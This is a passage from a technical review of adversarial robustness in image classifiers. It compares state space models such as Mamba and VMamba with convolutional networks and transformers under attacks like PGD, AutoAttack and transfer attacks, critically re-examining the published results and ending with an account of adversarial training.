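Ten-step PGD overstated the robustness of networks with standard training. On MNIST, Mamba kept 25.53% accuracy under this attack and S4 kept 4.57%, but AutoAttack reduced them to 0.09% and 0.07%. The paper attributes the difference between the two models under PGD partly to Mamba's flexibility.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the state space model, because the other parts of each layer differ. S4 and DSS follow the state space model with a linear layer and nonlinear functions, Mega adds a two-layer block as well as attention, and S5 has only a normalisation step. S5's low accuracy may come from its lack of these extra layers. The tables give one figure per network and no spread over repeated training runs, so gaps of one or two points are weak evidence of a real difference.

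### Attention, overfitting and adaptive scaling

To see what attention contributes, Qi and colleagues measured how much the internal features of an image and its perturbed copy differed before and after each component of the adversarially trained networks. The state space component increased the difference in every network. In Mamba after TRADES, the mean squared difference grew more than fortyfold, which they take as evidence of an error explosion. Because this measure is squared, the difference itself grew roughly sixfold, which is strong amplification but not an unlimited error.

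Linear layers and attention both reduced the difference, but attention reduced it more. Qi and colleagues suggest that attention rescales the state space model's output according to its content, which lets training bring the features of the perturbed image closer to those of the original.

After PGD training, attention reduced the feature difference by more than 90% on training images but by only about 60% on test images. By the end of training, Mega's accuracy on perturbed images was over 40 percentage points higher for training images than for test images. Its test accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 40.53% after 39 passes through the data, then fell to 30.68%.

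Qi and colleagues call this robust overfitting, but on CIFAR-10 Mega's accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 25.79% to 25.26%. Most of the ten points that Mega lost therefore did not reflect real robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, Mega did lose robustness, and its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 5.88% to 1.08%.

Their remedy, adaptive scaling, imitates the rescaling without comparing positions. It replaces each output y of the state space model with

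σ(L₁(y)) ⊙ y + σ(L₂(y))

where L₁ and L₂ are learned linear functions and σ is ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The first term scales each entry of the output and the second shifts it. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Network and training | No scaling | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, PGD | 30.90% | 32.83% | 32.52% | 33.64% |
| S4, TRADES | 30.55% | 35.92% | 34.69% | 33.96% |
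| DSS, PGD | 31.65% | 28.48% | 33.71% | 33.89% |
| DSS, TRADES | 32.55% | 37.56% | 35.19% | 36.78% |

Robust accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by 1.6 to 5.4 points, and accuracy on unaltered images rose in all 12. The best result, 37.56%, is close to Mega's 37.50%. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by less than one point between the best and final checkpoints. In the remaining case, DSS with ReLU after PGD training, accuracy rose from 37.31% to 40.68% under ten-step PGD but fell by three points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, these two training methods gained at most 0.7 points under AutoAttack.

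Adaptive scaling works moderately well on CIFAR-10, but some of the gain may come from a larger network, because the module adds weights and nonlinear functions to every layer. Adding an equally large module that does not rescale the output would test this.

### VMamba and Vim on ImageNet

In *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, Du, Li and Xu (2024) attacked much larger networks, which process photographs in patches. They compared VMamba mainly with Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and, like VMamba, lowers the resolution in stages. They compared Vim with DeiT, a plain vision transformer. The L∞ budget was 1/255, and PGD took five steps of 0.5/255. The success rates in the table were calculated from the accuracies.

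| Network | Unaltered | FGSM | Five-step PGD | PGD success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T (tiny) | 81.2% | 33.8% | 7.3% | 91% |
| VMamba-T | 82.2% | 48.6% | 28.3% | 66% |
| Swin-S (small) | 83.2% | 45.9% | 18.3% | 78% |
| VMamba-S | 83.5% | 53.4% | 34.5% | 59% |
| Swin-B (base) | 83.5% | 49.8% | 21.6% | 74% |
| VMamba-B | 83.2% | 53.9% | 33.8% | 59% |
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 40.5% | 16.4% | 79% |
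| Vim-S | 80.5% | 53.4% | 36.1% | 55% |

VMamba's lead over Swin under PGD shrinks from 21.0 points for the tiny models to 16.2 for the small and 12.2 for the base. Swin becomes more robust as it grows, whereas VMamba stops improving after the small size.

A second version of Vim-S moves its 16×16 window by 8 pixels at a time instead of 16, so it reads 729 overlapping patches instead of 196. Its accuracy under PGD was higher, at 41.4%, which is the opposite of what one would expect if errors accumulated along the scan. This version also had extra training, so the longer sequence may not be the cause.

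Du and colleagues conclude that VMamba is more robust than transformers, but five attack steps at this budget are weak evidence for that. The steps are large enough for every pixel to reach the edge of the budget, and the loss has less room to curve within 1/255 than within 8/255. However, the paper does not show that the success rate had stopped rising by the fifth step, and it reports neither AutoAttack nor an attack that queries the network without gradients.

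### The gradient through Δ

The paper's own analysis contains stronger evidence that PGD missed perturbations. Du and colleagues repeated the attack while blocking the gradient through one parameter. The table shows VMamba's accuracy under each version of the attack.

| Gradient blocked | VMamba-T | VMamba-S | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
| A | 28.3% | 34.5% | 33.8% |
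| B | 32.7% | 45.6% | 41.8% |
| C | 29.6% | 34.2% | 42.9% |
| Δ | 31.9% | 27.8% | 23.2% |

Blocking A makes no difference. Unlike the other three parameters, A is a learned constant, so no gradient can reach the pixels through it. This is a simpler explanation than Du and colleagues' inference that PGD has trouble estimating A's gradient.

Blocking B weakens the attack at every model size, but blocking C weakens it clearly only at the base size. PGD evidently uses the information that passes through these parameters. Du and colleagues call B and C the main source of VMamba's vulnerability and suggest making the network depend on them less. The test does not establish that B and C are the main source, since an attacker could still find the same perturbations in another way.

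The effect reverses for Δ. On the two larger networks, the attack succeeds more often when it ignores part of the true gradient. Du and colleagues interpret this as a defensive ability of Δ that grows with network size, but it is also a clear symptom of gradient masking. Δ multiplies the stored state through an exponential, so its gradient may change quickly as pixel values change, though the experiment does not show why using the full gradient weakens the attack.

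VMamba-B's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 23.2%, close to the 21.6% measured for Swin-B. The 1.6-point difference does not establish that VMamba-B is more robust, because Swin-B faced only one version of the attack. At the small size, VMamba still leads by 9.5 points. At the tiny size, the attack works best with the full gradient and the 21-point gap remains, so the tiny model's lead is the best-supported part of the claim. A fairer test would attack VMamba both with and without Δ's gradient and use the result of the stronger attack for each image.

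### Attacks on single patches

Du and colleagues also used Patch-Fool, which confines the perturbation to a few 16×16 patches instead of limiting how much each pixel can change. They ran the attack for 250 steps on 2,500 images, choosing the patches at random. With one patch attacked, accuracy was 59.7% for VMamba-B and 43.7% for Swin-B. With four patches, about 2% of the image, accuracy fell to 10.2% for VMamba-B and 2.2% for Swin-B.

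The differences among transformers were larger. One patch left DeiT-S with 6.6% and Swin-S with 52.6%, although both use attention. Vim-S, which cuts the image into patches as DeiT-S does, kept 63.5%. The type of sequence model is therefore not the only factor, and Swin's windows may limit how far the effect of one patch spreads.

Attacks on patches near the centre of the image hurt VMamba-T most. Du and colleagues attribute this to a scan that ends near the centre, but VMamba's four scans run from one edge of the image to the other. The effect may instead arise because photographs usually show their subject near the centre.

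They saw further signs of accumulating errors when they blacked out random parts of images. VMamba lost more accuracy when the missing pixels were scattered than when the same number formed whole patches. But Swin, which has no recurrence, must have an even larger gap between the two cases, because it did better than VMamba with missing patches and worse with scattered pixels. The pattern therefore does not show that errors accumulate through the state.

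### Transfer between designs

In tests by Du and colleagues, perturbations transferred best between networks with a similar overall layout. Perturbations computed on Swin-T lowered VMamba-T's accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while those from DeiT-Ti, the smallest DeiT, lowered it only to 79.4%. VMamba-T's perturbations lowered Swin-T's accuracy from 81.2% to 68.4%. For Vim, transfer was stronger with plain transformers than with Swin. Perturbations from Vim-S lowered the accuracy of ViT-S, a small plain transformer, from 74.7% to 58.3%, but that of Swin-S only from 83.2% to 79.3%.

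The surrogate's training or exact version also matters. Perturbations from VMamba-B left Swin-B at 80.0% accuracy, while those from a second base-size VMamba left it at 68.8%. The two surrogates' own accuracy under PGD differed by less than one point, so a network's resistance to attack is a poor predictor of how well its perturbations work on other networks.

### Later tests of Mamba classifiers

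The survey *Mamba in Vision* (2024) repeats the claim that VMamba resists attacks better than transformers, adding that the advantage is greatest in small models. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024), the tiny and small VMamba models beat Swin under FGSM but the base model did not, and white-box PGD reduced every network's accuracy almost to zero. These results replicate the smaller models' lead under a weak attack and its decline with size, but they do not support the broader claim.

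More recent work has barely tested the remaining lead with stronger attacks. In *Is Mamba Reliable for Medical Imaging?*, Latibari, Nazari and colleagues attack Mamba classifiers on MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images, but their white-box methods are again FGSM and PGD. They also test hidden patches, noise, blur and simulated hardware faults. *BadViM* (2025) attacks Vim and VMamba by tampering with their training data, so that a hidden pattern later triggers an error. Its success rates measure a weakness the attacker planted, so they cannot be compared with those of perturbations computed on an untampered network.

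Among these studies, only Qi and colleagues report AutoAttack results for Mamba. After standard training, their networks have near-zero accuracy under attack at 8/255, so a selective state space model gives no protection by itself at that perturbation size. Because these networks are far smaller than VMamba and read one pixel at a time, the results do not show whether fooling VMamba-T takes a larger perturbation than fooling Swin-T.

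## Convolutional networks, transformers and state space models compared under ordinary training

Before anyone attacked a state space image classifier, researchers disagreed about whether transformers resist adversarial perturbations better than convolutional networks. Most tests used public networks trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs. These networks differ in size, training data and training method as well as architecture, so a gap in robustness between two of them can have several causes.

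### Convolutional networks differ among themselves

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 convolutional ImageNet networks from seven families. They tested every network on the same 1,000 images, excluding those it misclassified. For each remaining image, they used iterative FGSM to search for the smallest successful L∞ perturbation and the Carlini-Wagner attack to search for the smallest successful L2 perturbation. A second run on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly gave consistent results.

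Smaller perturbations were enough to fool more accurate networks. The average perturbation size fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, so reducing error from 40% to 20% reduced robustness about as much as reducing it from 20% to 10%. Networks from the same family had similar robustness even when their sizes differed, so Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than the number of parameters. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, fooling deeper networks took slightly larger L∞ perturbations.

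The L2 trend may be partly an artefact of how Su and colleagues adjusted for the networks' different image sizes. They divided each L2 length by the number of pixels, but the L2 length of a fixed change per pixel grows only with the square root of that number, so the division overcorrects. If every pixel changes by the same amount, the adjusted L2 length is 1.75 times as large for a MobileNet with 128×128 inputs as for one with 224×224 inputs, and the MobileNets with larger inputs are also more accurate. The L∞ trend does not have this problem.

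Success rates were sometimes useless for ranking these networks. Targeted FGSM succeeded on less than 3% of images at every setting, and allowing larger perturbations made it less successful. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting κ, which requires the target class's score to exceed all the others by at least κ. With κ = 40, the attack almost never succeeded on one of the MobileNets, although small perturbations fooled that network more easily than most. Networks produce scores on different scales, so a gap of 40 that is easy to reach on one network may be impossible on another.

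### The claim that transformers are more robust

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, reported that transformers were much more robust than convolutional networks. When they ran AutoAttack with an L∞ budget on 1,000 ImageNet images, a plain vision transformer (ViT) kept 59.8% accuracy, while no convolutional network kept more than 16.7%.

All the networks were public checkpoints that their designers had tuned separately. The three ViTs had 49 to 304 million parameters and were trained first on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images, and then on ImageNet. The convolutional networks had 2 to 28 million parameters, except for VGG16, which had 138 million. Most of them were trained only on ImageNet.

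The extra training data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Two of the convolutional networks were trained on even larger datasets of 100 million and 940 million images, and Shao and colleagues found that pretraining on unaltered images did not significantly improve robustness. Larger models were not always more robust either, since ViT-S/16 was more robust than ViT-B/16, which has nearly twice as many parameters.

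Attention alone does not guarantee the advantage. T2T-ViT-14, a transformer with an added module that merges neighbouring patches to capture fine detail, kept 12.9%, less than the best convolutional network. A version with ten more transformer blocks kept 20.8%. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger share of transformer blocks, but this version also has wider layers and 64 million parameters instead of 22 million.

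They also found that convolutional networks can close part of the gap by copying other features of transformers. ConvNeXt, for example, uses larger filters, cuts the image into patches and adopts the transformer's activation function and normalisation. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights around which the loss stays low, improved both the accuracy and robustness of ViTs.

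A test with certificates pointed the same way. Shao and colleagues put a separately trained noise remover in front of each network, classified many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the majority answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is 0.32. ViTs obtained significantly better certificates than convolutional networks. A weak attack cannot inflate this result, but the certificate covers the whole procedure of adding noise, removing it and voting. It therefore depends on how well each network handles noisy images and does not give the minimum perturbation of the network by itself.

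### Matching size and training

*In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how transformers fail, reports that early claims that transformers were more robust often rested on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller convolutional networks. According to the review, *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (Yutong Bai and colleagues, 2021) instead compared networks of similar size under matched training settings, such as ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer that needs no extra training data. In these comparisons, convolutional networks did as well as or better than transformers under PGD attacks.

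Shao and colleagues defend comparing separately tuned networks because a common training recipe may favour one architecture. A recipe developed for ResNets, for example, could leave a transformer poorly trained. This is a fair objection, but separate tuning makes it impossible to tell what the architecture contributes, and matched training comes closer to measuring that. Their results therefore show only which of the public networks were harder to attack in 2021.

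According to Mondal and Jagtap's review, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues (2021) found that strong PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks reduced the accuracy of ViTs to near zero, as they do with convolutional networks. This is consistent with the 59.8% that Shao and colleagues measured, because two networks can differ in robustness at a small perturbation budget and both fail completely at a larger one. The review attributes the 59.8% to a special form of adversarial training, but Shao and colleagues report it for public checkpoints.

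Transformers have a better record on difficult natural images, though this doesn't measure how they handle the worst perturbation an attacker could find. The review cites an accuracy of 28.1% for a transformer and 6.5% for a comparable convolutional network on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify. Francesco Pinto, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania (2022) questioned even this advantage in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, where ConvNeXt did about as well as the best transformers and neither kind of network was clearly better.

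### Sixteen networks under the same attacks

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik et al., 2024) compares all three kinds of network. The table gives accuracy under white-box L∞ attacks. MambaVision is a hybrid of Mamba and a transformer. The letters T, S and B stand for tiny, small and base.

| Network | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
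| ResNet-50 | 29.68% | 2.04% | 0.08% | 30.46% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 20.18% | 1.60% | 0.02% | 36.36% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 30.10% | 3.98% | 0.08% | 49.10% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 31.02% | 6.24% | 0.18% | 51.32% |
| ViT-T | 11.14% | 0.16% | 0.00% | 2.28% |
| ViT-S | 18.74% | 0.42% | 0.00% | 11.02% |
| ViT-B | 30.94% | 1.30% | 0.08% | 24.24% |
| Swin-T | 12.60% | 1.86% | 0.00% | 28.86% |
| Swin-S | 25.92% | 6.74% | 0.42% | 48.00% |
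| Swin-B | 30.14% | 9.76% | 0.70% | 54.76% |
| VMamba-T | 24.00% | 5.16% | 0.28% | 42.90% |
| VMamba-S | 32.54% | 10.90% | 0.84% | 48.42% |
| VMamba-B | 33.10% | 9.88% | 0.40% | 51.24% |
| MambaVision-T | 18.38% | 3.04% | 0.16% | 46.18% |
| MambaVision-S | 23.80% | 4.46% | 0.30% | 53.42% |
| MambaVision-B | 28.80% | 6.40% | 0.72% | 52.68% |

The ranking of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B and VMamba-T depends on the perturbation budget. ViT-B has the highest accuracy at 1/255 but the lowest at 2/255, where VMamba-T has the highest. At 4/255, accuracy is close to zero for all four models. The figures are all multiples of 0.02%, which fits a test set of 5,000 images, so ViT-B's 0.08% would be four images and ConvNeXt-T's 0.02% would be one.

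FGSM at 8/255 makes most of the networks look far more robust than they are. Twelve of the 16 kept between 30% and 55% accuracy under this attack, but PGD at 4/255 left every network below 1%. Any perturbation within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so almost all the images that the networks still classified correctly under FGSM have adversarial perturbations that FGSM did not find. For 13 of the networks, accuracy was higher under FGSM at 8/255 than under PGD at 1/255.

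The three exceptions are the plain ViTs. A single FGSM step of 8/255 works comparatively well on them, perhaps because their loss is closer to linear along the step. ViT-B therefore kept less accuracy under FGSM than ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T and VMamba-T, although it kept the most of the four under PGD at 1/255.

Model size explains much of the remaining variation. At 1/255, going from tiny to base adds 9 to 20 points within each family, while the five base-size networks lie within 4.3 points of each other. Comparing networks of different sizes can therefore favor either architecture, since ViT-B leads ConvNeXt-T by 11 points and ConvNeXt-B leads ViT-T by 20. Networks with the same size label can also differ in size. DeiT-S and Swin-S are both labeled "small", but DeiT-S has 22 million parameters and Swin-S has 50 million.

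Malik and colleagues identify only ViT-B as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so its 12-point lead over ViT-S at 1/255 could come from its size, its training data or both. Without that pretraining, ViT-S kept less accuracy than ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-S, Swin-S or VMamba-S at every PGD budget. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' finding that transformers have no general advantage over convolutional networks.

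Within every family, the more accurate networks were also more robust to perturbations of 1/255. Su and colleagues had found that robustness fell as accuracy rose, but the two results are compatible if that trend came mainly from differences between families. Within three of the families, they had also found that deeper networks were slightly more robust.

Among networks with the same size label, VMamba has the highest accuracy under PGD at both 1/255 and 2/255. At the base size, it leads ConvNeXt-B by only 2.1 points at 1/255 and Swin-B by only 0.1 points at 2/255. At 1/255, it leads Swin by 3.0 points at the base size and 11.4 points at the tiny size. The tiny-size lead is about half what Du and colleagues measured with five-step PGD. They also made PGD stronger against the two larger VMambas by blocking one of the gradients, so those two models' leads could shrink further.

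All of these budgets are rather large for the networks in the table. Even at 1/255, PGD made each network misclassify about two-thirds or more of the images it had classified correctly, so the median minimum perturbation is below one pixel level for all 16. Budgets of a fraction of a level would separate the networks better. Shao and colleagues probably measured their 59.8% at such a budget, since no network here kept more than 33.1% at 1/255.

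The test images were also easier than average. ViT-B classifies 84.4% of the full ImageNet test set correctly, but it classified 89.1% of these images correctly even with perturbations computed on ResNet-50. These accuracies therefore can't be compared directly with results on the full test set.

### Low and high frequencies

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from slow changes in brightness across the whole picture (low frequencies) to alternation from one pixel to the next (high frequencies). The discrete cosine transform calculates how much of each pattern the image contains. Shao and colleagues used it to limit a perturbation to one band of frequencies:

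1. Run PGD and subtract the original image to get the perturbation.
2. Transform the perturbation into frequencies.
3. Set the frequencies outside the chosen band to zero.
4. Transform the result back and add it to the original image.

Malik and colleagues also used PGD with such a filter. The table gives accuracy for nine of their networks.

| Network | Low frequencies, 8/255 | High frequencies, 2/255 | High frequencies, 8/255 |
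|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.42% | 43.58% | 16.38% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 91.76% | 26.46% | 4.40% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.62% | 39.26% | 8.76% |
| ViT-T | 53.02% | 38.48% | 5.52% |
| ViT-S | 72.84% | 46.48% | 11.08% |
| ViT-B | 80.68% | 61.84% | 26.18% |
| Swin-B | 94.72% | 40.50% | 9.30% |
| VMamba-T | 93.02% | 32.50% | 5.74% |
| VMamba-B | 94.28% | 45.44% | 10.36% |

ViT-B withstands high-frequency perturbations best, while ConvNeXt, Swin and VMamba withstand low-frequency ones better. At 2/255, each ViT beats the other newer designs with the same size label. At 8/255, only ViT-B keeps its lead, and both ViT-T and ViT-S fall below ResNet-50. The paper's claim that ViTs in general are the most robust to high frequencies is therefore only partly true. Pretraining may account for some of ViT-B's advantage here too.

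The simplest interpretation is that a network is sensitive to the frequencies it relies on. Shao and colleagues base this view on their filtered attacks and on pictures of the networks' internal features, in which convolutional networks responded more to edges and other fine structure. Hybrids that added convolutional layers or merged neighbouring patches picked up more of this detail and became more accurate but less robust, as one would expect if fine patterns help classification but are easy for an attacker to change. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of predictive features that people do not use.

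Frequency only partly describes what a network relies on. Each wave pattern in an image also has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its light and dark bands). According to Mondal and Jagtap, Kim and colleagues found that changes to phase fooled ViT, DeiT and Swin much more easily than ResNets. But Swin-B resisted low-frequency perturbations better than any other network that Malik's group tested. A network can evidently resist low-frequency perturbations and still be fooled by changes to phase.

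Filtering a perturbation into low- and high-frequency parts makes the two bands harder to compare because it changes the perturbation's size in each. Suppose PGD, with a budget of one level, changes four neighbouring pixels by +1, −1, +1 and +1. A filter that keeps only their average leaves a low-frequency part of +0.5 on each pixel. The remainder, the high-frequency part, is +0.5, −1.5, +0.5 and +0.5. Unless the sizes are corrected afterwards, the low-frequency part uses only half the budget and the high-frequency part exceeds it.

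The low-frequency attack also appears weak. When the budget rose from 12/255 to 16/255, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 87.74% to 87.86% and all three MambaVision networks improved slightly, so the attack must have missed some perturbations that cause misclassification.

Robustness in one frequency band gives little protection against an attacker who can use both low and high frequencies. At a perturbation size of 2/255, ViT-B kept 90.28% accuracy under low-frequency changes and 61.84% under high-frequency ones, but only 1.30% when PGD could use all frequencies. If a low-frequency change reduces an image's margin by 40% and a high-frequency change reduces it by 70%, only the two combined change the prediction.

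### Why a perturbation computed on one network can fool another

A transfer attack works if the surrogate's gradient points in roughly the right direction for the target. Tao and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that different networks learn similar classifiers. The linear estimate of the margin shows that a little similarity is enough for an attack to transfer.

Suppose the attacker moves every pixel value by ε against the sign of the surrogate's gradient, and the target's gradient has the same sign on a share p of the values. If all entries of the target's gradient have the same magnitude, then

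fall in the target's margin ≈ (2p − 1) · ε‖∇g‖₁

where ∇g is the gradient of the target's margin. With p = 1 the transferred perturbation is as good as a white-box one, and with p = 0.5 its effects cancel. In between, the attacker needs a budget 1/(2p − 1) times the minimum L∞ perturbation. For an image whose minimum is one pixel level, a transferred perturbation of eight levels succeeds once the signs agree on just over 56% of the values.

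A low transfer rate may therefore mean only that the two gradients have little in common.

PGD can fit its perturbation too closely to the surrogate. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack that uses momentum, reduces this problem. At each step it multiplies the direction accumulated so far by a constant μ and adds the new gradient divided by its L1 norm:

vₖ₊₁ = μvₖ + ∇J(xₖ) / ‖∇J(xₖ)‖₁

It then moves each pixel by a fixed amount along the sign of v. Directions that recur build up in v, while those that appear at only one point fade. The recurring ones are presumably more likely to work on another network. Tao and colleagues instead divide v by its recent typical size at each pixel, so pixels can move by different amounts. They report better transfer and less noticeable changes.

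### Which networks fool each other

Malik and colleagues computed FGSM perturbations on each of their 16 networks and applied them to all the others. The table shows some of the results, with tiny networks and ResNet-50 as surrogates. Lower accuracy means stronger transfer. The one white-box result is in brackets.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-S | ViT-S | Swin-S | VMamba-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
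| ResNet-50 | (30.46%) | 82.20% | 84.74% | 85.00% | 83.24% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 77.96% | 61.96% | 82.74% | 71.88% | 71.46% |
| ViT-T | 82.68% | 86.56% | 50.04% | 79.72% | 88.30% |
| Swin-T | 82.82% | 72.12% | 80.66% | 56.22% | 76.06% |
| VMamba-T | 80.20% | 73.80% | 83.64% | 76.38% | 66.34% |

For each of the four newer designs, perturbations from the surrogate in the same family reduce accuracy the most. The difference is largest for ViT-S, whose accuracy falls to 50% under perturbations from ViT-T but stays above 80% under all the others. For VMamba-S, perturbations from ConvNeXt-T are almost as effective as those from VMamba-T.

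Transfer does not follow the division into convolutional, attention and state space models. Perturbations from ConvNeXt-T fool Swin-S more often than those from ViT-T do, although Swin and ViT both use attention. Perturbations from ConvNeXt-T also fool Swin-S and VMamba-S more often than they fool ResNet-50, although ConvNeXt and ResNet are both convolutional. ConvNeXt, Swin and VMamba have similar overall layouts and lower the resolution in stages, while ViT keeps the same patches throughout. Du and colleagues saw a similar pattern.

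The pattern is clearer under MI-FGSM at the same budget. Malik's group tested two versions of VMamba, and the earlier tables show the newer one.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-T | Swin-T | VMamba-T, newer | VMamba-T, older |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-S | 66.66% | 17.96% | 70.16% | 39.50% | 43.58% | 40.28% |
| ViT-S | 79.90% | 82.24% | 31.34% | 70.90% | 83.24% | 77.26% |
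| VMamba-S, newer | 65.62% | 42.32% | 71.84% | 46.86% | 12.46% | 40.32% |
| VMamba-S, older | 71.66% | 48.94% | 70.62% | 39.82% | 50.74% | 22.84% |
| DenseNet-161 | 46.92% | 63.50% | 67.84% | 68.06% | 65.66% | 67.02% |
| VGG-16 | 77.46% | 78.68% | 80.52% | 80.84% | 78.94% | 83.52% |

Perturbations from the older VMamba-S fool Swin-T more often than they fool the newer VMamba-T. Perturbations from the newer VMamba-S work about equally well on the older VMamba-T and on ConvNeXt-T. A shared state space layer is therefore not enough to make two networks vulnerable to the same perturbations. Differences in version and training seem to matter at least as much.

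Transfer between architectures also depends on the attack. ConvNeXt-T had 71.40% accuracy on images perturbed using VMamba-S and FGSM, and 42.32% when MI-FGSM was used instead. Iterative attacks with momentum, such as MI-FGSM, are an exception to the earlier finding that single-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones. Shao and colleagues had chosen FGSM for their transfer tests because of that finding.

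In 2018, Su and colleagues ran transfer attacks on all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks. Perturbations from the VGG networks fooled all the other networks well, while those from most other networks worked only within their own family. They suggested identifying an unknown network's architecture by checking which surrogate's perturbations fool it. VGG no longer stands out in the table, where VGG-16 is a worse surrogate than DenseNet-161 for every target, including ResNet-50. The cause of the change is unclear because the attacks and the training of the targets differ from those of 2018.

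Mahmood and colleagues combined a ViT with a large ResNet to use weak transfer as a defence. Mondal and Jagtap report that the pair resisted black-box attacks much better, because one perturbation rarely fooled both. The choice of partners is probably important, since the tables show that few perturbations fool both a ViT and a ConvNeXt, but many fool both a Swin and a ConvNeXt. An attacker could also compute the perturbation on two surrogates at once, a transformer and a convolutional network.

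Transfer does not account for all of the drops in accuracy. The easier test images matter here too. In other tests on 5,000 ImageNet images, ViT-B classified 97.5% correctly without perturbation, so its 89.1% accuracy under perturbations from ResNet-50 is a drop of about eight points. Random changes of 8/255 might cause part of that drop, and a control with random signs would show how much the surrogate's gradient adds.

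### Massive activations and the length of training

Robustness can also change during ordinary training while the architecture stays the same. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, link this to massive activations, a few values inside a network that grow orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Researchers first described them in large language models, but Fahradyan's group also found them in a ResNet-18 and two small ViTs, so they are not limited to transformers.

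The group trained these networks on small image datasets and repeatedly tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 0.0025, or about 0.64 pixel levels. Robust accuracy began to rise long after ordinary accuracy had levelled off, and massive activations appeared at about the same time.

The proposed mechanism relies on ReLU networks being piecewise linear. A unit with weights w and constant b switches on or off where w·x + b = 0, and the distance from its input x to that boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. For w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and x = (1, −0.5), the distance is 0.2. If the first entry of x grows to 100, the distance becomes 59.6, and a small change to x can no longer switch the unit. With fewer boundaries nearby, the network behaves more like a single linear function around each image.

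Fahradyan and colleagues tested the link by setting the four largest activations of a trained ViT Tiny to zero and comparing the effect with that of zeroing four random ones. Consistency is the share of predictions, correct or not, that stay the same under attack. Local complexity is the number of boundaries that cross a small region around each image.

| ViT Tiny | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
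|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| Four largest activations set to zero | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| Four random activations set to zero | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |

Removing the massive activations nearly halved consistency, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.5 points, so some of the effect may come from general damage to the network. Earlier work on language models found that replacing massive activations with their average value did almost no harm. Repeating the attack with that replacement would test whether robustness depends on the activations' size or only on their presence as constants.

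Having fewer boundaries nearby does not by itself make a network robust, since a linear classifier has none and FGSM can still fool it easily. The paper's proof covers only fully connected networks with residual connections, without attention or normalisation.

The study suggests another way that a comparison of architectures could go wrong, although it does not rank them itself. If robustness keeps changing after accuracy has settled, two networks with the same accuracy may differ in robustness because one was trained for longer. It is also unclear whether longer training raises or lowers robustness, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it made their convolutional networks easier to attack. Because batch normalisation prevents the late gain in robustness, Fahradyan's group removed it from its ResNet-18. Many public ResNets include it, so longer ordinary training may not make them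 harder to attack.

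## How adversarial training changes the comparison

PGD at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of every ordinarily trained network in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* almost to zero. Some adversarially trained ImageNet networks keep about 30% accuracy at 8/255, and the best keep about 60% at 4/255. These networks also differ in training recipe, which can matter more than architecture.

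### The min-max objective

Aleksander Madry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the sum, over all training images, of max J(x + δ, y; θ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximum is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. One training step goes as follows:

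1. Take a batch of training images and their labels.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run a few PGD steps on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small distance against that gradient and discard the perturbations.

The attack has to start again for the next batch because the weights have changed.

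Adversarial training increases the minimum perturbation. In a linear classifier, for example, the attacked image stays on the correct side of the decision boundary only if the margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁, which means that the minimum perturbation exceeds ε.

Suppose each image has 101 values, measured from mid-grey. In one class, the first value is 0.4 in 95% of images and −0.4 in the rest, and the other 100 values are always 0.02. The other class has the opposite signs. A classifier that gives every value the same weight gets every image right, because the other 100 values together outweigh a misleading first value. Its minimum perturbation is 6.1 pixel levels for most images and just over 4 for the rest. A classifier that uses only the first value gets 5% of images wrong, but changing any of its correct answers requires a perturbation of 102 levels.

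| Classifier | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 101 values | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| First value only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

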